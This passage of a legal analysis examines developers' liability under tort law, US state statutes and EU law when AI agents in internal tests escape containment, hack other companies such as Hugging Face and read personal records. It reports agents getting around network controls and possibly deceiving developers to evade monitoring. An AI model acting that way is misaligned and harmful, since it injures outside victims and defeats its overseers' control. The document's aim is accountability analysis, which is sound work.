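Trespass to goods covers direct interference with someone's belongings. In *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, Mr Justice Saini (2026) applied it to spyware. In 2018 Saudi Arabia infected two iPhones belonging to Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist living in London, with Pegasus, which can read a phone's data and turn on its microphone and camera. The judge held that this was a trespass because the spyware wrote code to the phones' storage and used their hardware without permission. The claimant's solicitors, Leigh Day, put the award at more than £3 million in *High Court rules that Kingdom of Saudi Arabia should compensate UK based* (2026). Most of it was for lost earnings, with £100,000 for psychiatric injury, and he claimed nothing separately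 for the trespass.

The reasoning would help Hugging Face, because a court that treats altering a computer's contents as interference with the computer doesn't have to decide whether data is property. But the precedent is weak, because nobody argued the other side after Saudi Arabia stopped defending the case. The textbook passage that Saini adopted also concerns "a deliberate attempt" to manipulate data, and nobody at OpenAI meant to get into Hugging Face the way the people who used Pegasus meant to get into the phones.

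An older case favors the developer. In *National Coal Board v Evans* (1951), contractors digging a trench damaged an electric cable they had no reason to know was there. The Court of Appeal held that this wasn't trespass because the contractors weren't at fault. A developer whose agent escaped through an unknown flaw would make the same argument. If the developer was careless, a trespass claim might still get around the bar on recovering purely financial loss, but, as Hart noted, this is untested.

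A trespass claim faces a further obstacle in American law. Saini relied partly on *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), in which a California appeal court treated hacking a telephone company's system as trespass. Seven years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's highest court ruled against Intel, which had sued a former employee for emailing thousands of its staff, because the emails hadn't damaged the computers or interfered with how they worked. Under that rule, an agent that only copies files probably doesn't commit a trespass. The agents that took control of Hugging Face's servers came closer, but Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI intended the interference or knew it was practically certain.

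The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, closely fits Hugging Face's losses. It is a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, and it counts the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems. However, the defendant must have gained access intentionally. The Act also bars claims for the negligent design of software, and a developer would probably cite that bar if a claimant sued under the Act for carelessness.

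The agents plainly meant to get into Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan argues that an AI agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the sense the law needs, whether or not it is conscious. But those intentions aren't thereby OpenAI's, because a company normally intends something only if people who act for it do, and OpenAI's staff didn't learn what their agents had done until a week after the attack ended. The claim would be much stronger against a developer whose staff watched a break-in happen and let the agents continue. For other cases, Ramakrishnan suggests that judges use the Act to define a new duty of care, so that a developer would be liable for carelessly letting a model do what the Act forbids.

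In England, people whose personal information an agent has read may have a better claim than the company that stored it. The tort of misuse of private information protects anyone who had a reasonable expectation of privacy, unless another interest outweighs that expectation. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), Mr Justice Saini accepted that a misuse can be unintentional if the defendant did something with the information rather than merely failing to protect it. An agent that opens personal records, as Claude did in January 2026, is doing something with them. The claimant would still have to persuade a judge to treat Claude's act as Anthropic's.

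### Finding out whose model it was

A claimant has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face couldn't tell at first whose agents had attacked it, and some of Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed a break-in. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim must still prove who caused the harm. Courts can help identify the wrongdoer, but only if the victim knows about the attack. An American claimant can often sue an unnamed defendant and then demand records from companies that might identify it, and English judges can order a third party caught up in a wrong to name the wrongdoer. Hugging Face could have asked for records from Modal, whose customer's program the agents had used as a base.

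A claimant who knew only that some frontier model was responsible might cite *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). In that case, California's highest court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken sue several manufacturers without proving which one had made the pills. Each manufacturer was liable in proportion to its market share. The comparison is poor because each of those manufacturers had sold the same dangerous drug, whereas most AI developers may have had no agents running outside their control on the day of a given attack.

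### Whether liability keeps developers quiet

Victims who haven't noticed a break-in depend on the developer to tell them, and liability gives the developer a reason not to investigate. Ramakrishnan considers this disincentive one of the most serious defects of tort law for frontier AI. A company that investigates its own accidents produces the evidence claimants need to prove causation, and it may also produce evidence that it knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Other industries have this problem too, but their regulators often force companies to test their products. With AI, the public relies heavily on developers to discover the risks.

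Before Anthropic searched its own records, it faced no claims over the break-ins because no victim had come forward. Reviewing more test runs could only increase its potential liability.

Strict liability would give developers more reason not to keep records that establish causation, because once causation is clear the developer has nearly lost. Ramakrishnan makes this point about the choice between releasing a model's weights, which leaves no record of who uses it, and offering access through the developer's own servers, which does. The same applies to how long a developer stores its agents' network logs and written reasoning. A jury in a negligence case can treat poor record-keeping as carelessness, but under strict liability carelessness matters mainly for punitive damages.

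Anthropic's and OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that fear of liability doesn't necessarily stop developers from investigating and disclosing incidents. Anthropic searched its records and then widened the search, and OpenAI disclosed decisions that make it look careless. But the losses were small compared with the companies' resources, and Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward. A developer that privately discovered that its agent had killed someone would face a much harder choice about whether to disclose it.

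American evidence law generally bars a claimant from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so OpenAI's improved monitoring wouldn't count against it. Most courts don't extend that protection to investigation reports, which developers have most reason to fear.

One reply is to make reporting compulsory, as some recent statutes do for serious incidents. Developers would then have to disclose accidents they know about, but they can't report what they have never looked for. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that legislators add extra damages when a developer loses a case and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent, independent outsiders to check for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, he would also consider making the developer's directors personally liable. These penalties would give developers a reason to look for harm,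 but they apply only after a victim has sued and won, so a developer might still gamble that nobody will notice. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules would be enough, and concludes that independent inspectors need the legal power to check on developers before anything goes wrong.

Kierans and colleagues, one of whom works at Hugging Face, are more optimistic about developers' own incentives. They think voluntary safety standards already have some legal force, because courts use them to decide what reasonable care means. They also cite nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good governance can significantly reduce an operator's liability. But nuclear operators keep good records partly because inspectors check them, so the comparison is better evidence for outside audits than for leaving record-keeping to the developers.

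### Lawsuits and inquiries

The first wave of tort suits against frontier developers concerns customers' use of chatbots. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenager who killed himself alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps. A negligence suit over the Hugging Face attack would probably involve a similar dispute over whether OpenAI took reasonable care. OpenAI's concession about the early warning signs would give the claimant an unusually good starting point.

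A quick ruling on internal use is unlikely. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort case can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and that the parties settle most viable claims before then. Settlements also tend to keep the developer's records out of public view.

Inquiries by the US Senate, Australian authorities and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, could bring out evidence sooner. Unlike a private claimant, the FTC can demand documents without showing that anyone suffered a loss. It has to keep most of what it collects confidential, so a claimant would benefit mainly from its published findings. A Senate committee is freer to publish what it learns, and a claimant could use a company's public testimony against the company in court.

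The table compares the claims for harm caused by a developer's own use of an unreleased model.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Whether it covers internal use |
|---|---|---|
| American strict liability | An abnormally dangerous activity that caused physical harm of the expected kind | Possibly for hacking tests, probably not for everyday coding |
| Rule in Rylands v Fletcher | An exceptionally dangerous thing, an unusual use of land, an escape, and foreseeable damage to the claimant's land | Doubtful when the harm travels through a network |
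| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, causation and usually physical harm | Yes |
| Negligence with the malfunction doctrine | A duty of care, a clear malfunction and causation, though the developer can still show that it was careful | Yes, if courts adopt the doctrine |
| American product liability | A defect in something the defendant sold or distributed, and an injury that the defect caused | No |
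| Vicarious liability | A wrong that the model committed in the course of its work | Only if courts treat models like employees, which the UK taskforce rejects |
| Trespass to goods | Direct interference with the claimant's computer, with intent in the United States and at least fault in England | Doubtful if no person intended the intrusion |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without permission and a loss of at least $5,000 | Doubtful if no person intended the intrusion |
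| Misuse of private information (England) | A reasonable expectation of privacy and some use of the information by the defendant | Possibly, for people whose records an agent read |

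## How statutes and bills treat internal use

A legislature could end much of the uncertainty by naming the activity that carries strict liability. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that mention internal use, but none gives an injured party a claim for damages. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would go much further.

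### The ARCH Act

The institute promoted the bill, the ARCH Act, to state legislatures in July 2026. Section 5(a) classifies "the development, training, and release of a frontier AI model" as an abnormally dangerous activity, so judges would not have to weigh the Restatement factors. Section 5(b) makes frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes.

The bill never mentions internal use and doesn't define "development". A hacking test before release fits the ordinary meaning of the word, because the developer runs it to decide what safeguards the model needs. Section 5(a) explicitly covers training runs. Everyday coding is harder to classify, since an engineer who has a model fix a bug is using the model rather than developing it.

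A developer could argue that even tests fall outside section 5(a). The bill's definition of a developer refers to "development, training, evaluation, or release", but the dangerous activity is only "development, training, and release". The developer could argue from this difference that the drafters saw evaluation as separate and left it out. It could also argue that the second phrase describes one activity with three parts, which a company hasn't completed if it never releases the model. The institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), supports this argument a little, because it describes the targets as those who "develop and release" the most powerful systems and expresses the hope that liability will make models safe before release.

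The claimant has the better reading. Section 5(b), which imposes the liability, depends on the harm and doesn't repeat the list of activities. The bill also extends liability to everyone in a "chain of development", which includes any frontier developer whose work in "designing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, or releasing" a model contributed to the harm. The "or" means that a company can be in the chain without releasing anything. On this reading, even an accident during everyday coding would count if it did enough damage. Adding "evaluation and use" to section 5(a) would still save the claimant the cost of litigating the point.

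Internal use can satisfy the nexus clause, which sets out the connection a case needs with the state. The Act applies if a resident suffers the harm or if any of it happens in the state. It also applies if someone deployed the model to the state, sold it there or accessed it from there. When a developer's staff access an unreleased model from the developer's home state, a version of the Act enacted there could apply even if all the victims lived elsewhere.

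The Act exempts companies that only use, operate or host someone else's model. Section 6(b) denies this exemption to the developer itself and to affiliates under common management, so a developer can't claim it for using its own model. Cloud companies and outside testing firms would normally be exempt. The Act would therefore put the whole cost of an accident like Anthropic's on Anthropic, although a victim could still sue Irregular for negligence.

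Section 4(b) also removes the defense that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. OpenAI could not avoid liability under the Act by showing that nobody expected hundreds of agents to organize an attack.

### The Hugging Face breach under the ARCH Act

Strict liability under the Act begins only when the harm reaches one of four thresholds:

- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
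- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The breach injured nobody, and nothing Hugging Face has described comes near $1 billion in property damage. The Act also doesn't define property, so the company would first have to argue about whether stolen credentials and code count.

The infrastructure threshold is the only one without a number. It covers infrastructure as federal law defines it, and "any model or asset" whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, health or safety. The federal definition refers to "systems and assets", so "model" may be a slip for "system". Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, might still try to rely on the word, but it would have to show that the attack seriously disrupted something the state depends on, and the agents' one change to its code never reached a product.

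None of the other known break-ins of 2026 would qualify either. The hypothetical attack on a hospital supplier might qualify, despite causing only $7.6 million in losses, because it postponed operations and switched off oxygen alarms.

Deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over twelve months, and deaths and injuries count together if they come from models of the same developer. This helps claimants in principle, but it makes each victim's right to sue depend on harm to other people. If 499 people are hurt, none of them can sue under the Act, and if a 500th is hurt, the developer may be the only one who knows.

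Plaintiffs whose harm falls below the thresholds may still be able to sue under the common law. Section 5(a) declares the activity abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law of this State", without limiting that to catastrophes, and Section 8 preserves every existing claim. The brain-damaged patient in the hospital example could therefore bring an ordinary common-law claim and cite the declaration to settle whether the activity is abnormally dangerous. The institute's summary is narrower, calling frontier development ultrahazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm", but a court would normally give the enacted text more weight. Hugging Face would gain little from a common-law claim because the rule mainly covers physical harm.

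### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is a transparency law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

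Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so giving METR an unreleased model to evaluate is not deployment. The developer's own use of the model is not deployment either. A strict liability rule that applied only to "deployment" in this sense would therefore not cover internal use.

Several provisions of SB 53 cover internal use. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they review their safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and how they handle the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment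 of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 doesn't define "internal use" or "extensively". The better reading is that "internal use" has its ordinary meaning, which can include evaluation, because the law mentions evaluation only to narrow the definitions of deployment and of one kind of incident. A developer could argue that a short hacking test is evaluation rather than internal use, since the law uses both terms, but that reading would exclude the kind of work that led to almost all the known break-ins.

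The law's threshold also fits experiments poorly because it counts the computing power that went into the particular model, so a small research model that is very good at hacking might not qualify. The ARCH Act instead applies the 10²⁶ figure to the company's training runs and has a separate test for what the model can do, so it could cover a small model from a large developer.

California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and the reporting form records whether the incident involved internal use. But most kinds of incident require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The other kind involves a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got around the network controls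 in July, but whether they did so by deception is debatable. The exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" wouldn't help OpenAI much, because its test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. So the largest known break-in by AI agents may not have been reportable under California law.

Lawmakers weakened earlier drafts of the California bill. According to a bill analysis for the Legislature, they narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the duty to publish assessments of internal use. Developers now send the state summaries of these assessments, but the summaries are confidential and the public can't request them. An injured party would have to get the full assessments from the developer during a lawsuit.

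Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 while complaining that it lacked "adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same definition of "deploy" and provisions on internal use as California's law.

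New York's RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model there without first filing a disclosure statement. The word "operate" covers internal use because it includes running a model for any purpose, whoever benefits. The Act also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

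Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Like New York's law, it bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Its definition of "deploy" excludes access for developing, evaluating or "researching" a model, a slightly broader exclusion than California's.

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. From 2028 an outside auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, which include managing the risks of internal use. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. It must also keep the full report for as long as a model "is deployed plus 5 years", which gives no clear period for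 a model that it never releases and shows that the drafters were thinking mainly of released models.

None of the three laws creates a claim for victims, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private claims. Only the state attorneys general can seek the main penalties, which reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. However, all three laws preserve rights under other law, so they don't prevent a court from imposing strict liability. They may also help victims prove negligence, because a developer that broke its own published framework would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

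A legislature could also narrow developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a different bill introduced in February as SB 3444, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill's synopsis doesn't distinguish released models from internal ones. Under such a law, victims of a disastrous test could lose negligence claims as well as strict liability claims.

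### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) addressed internal use more directly than any of the laws that followed. It would have required developers to assess a model and take reasonable care over safeguards before using it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model. It would also have barred such use if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

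This wording would have covered internal deployment from the first day, because an engineer who uses a model to write company software isn't training or evaluating it. It would also have covered using the model to build its successor, because the exception applied only to training and evaluating "the covered model" itself.

The exception covered testing only if it was "reasonable". A state lawyer could have argued that a hacking test was not a reasonable evaluation if it was connected to the internet through a server that agents had already taken over. Developers would also have had duties before training began, which included putting cybersecurity protections in place, being able to shut the model down, and taking reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

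The bill's duty to report incidents was also broader than SB 53's. It would have covered a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI's responders realized on 4 July 2026 that agents had taken control of the package server. If the bill had become law and the takeover had met that test, OpenAI would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours, by about 7 July. Testing resumed that day, and the attack on Hugging Face came four days later.

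SB 1047 was based on reasonable care, so it would not have created strict liability. But it would have let the attorney general recover damages, including punitive damages, and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalty could be up to $10 million. The penalty could apply to any violation that caused bodily harm, property damage or theft of property, with no minimum loss.

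Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His message, the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This is a fair criticism of a rule that covers routine coding, but a weaker one of a rule for hacking tests, which are dangerous because of what the developer is doing with the model, not because of the model's size.

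### The European Union

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates AI systems and general-purpose models but doesn't create a claim for damages. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a developer places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act describes as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment.

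OpenAI and Anthropic meant their hacking tests to be simulations, so the exclusion would probably have covered the tests if they had taken place in Europe. The exclusion depends on the kind of activity and does not require the containment to work. OpenAI's research runs with permitted web access look more like real-world testing, but the Act defines that term with finished systems in mind, so it fits these runs awkwardly.

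Recital 97 of the EU AI Act states that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Recitals explain a law's purpose and don't bind in the way its articles do. A developer whose model writes most of the code in its products would have trouble meeting that description. The recital also states that models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties, but that models used only for research and development before release should not. A frontier model that a company uses daily and never sells could come under any of these statements.

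The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further than the Act on this point. It is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security commits the companies that sign it to managing systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. An injured party can't sue for breach of the Code, though a judge might treat it as evidence of what careful developers do.

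The AI Act contains two short provisions on liability for experiments, in Articles 57 and 60. As the UK Human Rights Blog explains, each member state must set up at least one "regulatory sandbox", a supervised testing scheme for developers, and high-risk systems can be tested elsewhere only under strict conditions. In both kinds of testing, developers remain liable under existing EU and national law for damage they cause. Permission to experiment therefore doesn't protect them from claims, but victims must base their claims on other law.

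The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, could apply to internal use because it covers a product put into service after 9 December 2026 even if its maker never sells it. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use, and it defines "putting into service" as the first use of an unsold product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A French developer that ran its business with a model it never sold could therefore be liable if a defect in the model injured a hospital patient.

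Three limits make this less useful against the frontier developers:

- **Place.** The first use must be in the EU. A model that only staff in San Francisco use has not been put into service there, even if one of its agents injures a patient in Lyon.
- **Testing.** A developer would argue that a test is part of making the product and comes before its first use. The Directive makes the developer prove that it did not put the product into service, so doubt about the facts should help the patient.
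- **Defect.** The patient must show that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. David Hart calls the regime only "qualified" strict liability, because this test brings in some of the questions that a negligence claim raises.

The table sets out the wording of each text as it applies to a developer's own use.

| Text | Words that reach internal use | Treatment of testing | Can a victim claim under it? |
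|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (model bill) | "Development, training, and release"; all catastrophic harm | Not named, but probably part of development | Yes, above the thresholds |
| SB 53, California | "Development, storage, use, or deployment"; "internal use" | Excluded from "deploy" when a third party tests; otherwise unclear | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | As in California, plus "operating" | As in California | No |
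| SB 315, Illinois | As in California, plus "operate" | As in California, with "researching" also excluded | No |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Any use not exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation | Exempt from the main limits on use if reasonable | No, but the attorney general could recover damages |
| EU AI Act | Own use, unless purely internal and not essential to a product or service | Excluded before release, except in real-world conditions | No |
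| EU Product Liability Directive | Products made for the maker's own use | Unclear | Yes, for people injured by a defect |

### Three ways to write a strict liability rule

A legislature could impose strict liability for internal use by naming it as the covered activity, by attaching liability to harm regardless of the stage at which it occurs, or by imposing strict liability generally and exempting research that the developer keeps contained.

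Naming internal use follows the reasoning that a developer running its own model is like a blaster rather than a dynamite seller. It also avoids most of Ramakrishnan's objections, which concern customers. But a rule limited to unreleased models would have missed the few agents at Hugging Face that ran a model already on sale, and a developer could avoid it by selling early access to a few friendly customers. A rule based on who runs the model, and for whom, avoids both problems. For example, "operating a frontier model for the developer's own purposes, including testing" would cover OpenAI's agents whichever model they used.

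That rule would still miss some harm that begins inside the company. It wouldn't clearly cover harm caused by a thief running a stolen model, or harm caused after release by a flaw that an internal model passed on to its successor. It would also cover much harmless coding, though a developer whose coding agents rarely damage anything would rarely have to pay.

Section 5(b) of the ARCH Act attaches liability to harm, so it doesn't matter whether an accident happened during testing, deployment or something in between. But this also makes the developer liable for what its customers do. The Act limits that liability with very high thresholds, which exclude every known incident of 2026. Lowering them in all cases would make a developer liable for the crimes of a thief who learned to code from its chatbot. A drafter could instead keep the high thresholds for customers' conduct and drop them for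 the developer's own use of its models.

An exemption for contained research would protect useful tests and reward developers for isolating them, but its effect depends on what "contained" means. If it means that the developer intended to contain the model, the exemption would cover the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's four break-ins, since the developers in both cases thought they had cut off internet access. If it means that the containment held, the exemption would protect the developer only when no outsider had been harmed. That version would mainly disadvantage visitors inside the laboratory, like the evaluator whose wrist the robotic arm broke.

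The table shows how each rule would apply to six events, assuming that the second rule has no threshold and that the third rule's exemption ends when containment fails.

| Event | Names internal use | Harm at any stage | Exempts contained research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a hacking test break into another company | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A coding agent damages a stranger's computers | Covered | Covered | Covered |
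| An experiment injures a visitor in the laboratory | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| A thief attacks a hospital with a stolen unreleased model | Probably missed | Covered | Covered |
| An internal model's mistake makes a released model dangerous | Doubtful | Covered | Covered |
| A customer uses a released model to commit a crime | Missed | Covered | Covered |

A more useful exemption would depend on something an inspector could check before the test, such as whether the machines had any connection to an outside network. OpenAI's package server and Anthropic's misconfigured environments would both have failed that check. To qualify, a developer would have to disconnect the machines and keep proof that it had. The statute could put the burden of proof on the developer, because the developer has the records.

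None of these rules would by itself compensate Hugging Face, because a court may limit strict liability to physical harm if the statute doesn't list the losses it covers. The three state laws already define property as "tangible or intangible". A drafter could use that phrase and add the costs of investigating a break-in and restoring the systems, as the federal anti-hacking statute does.
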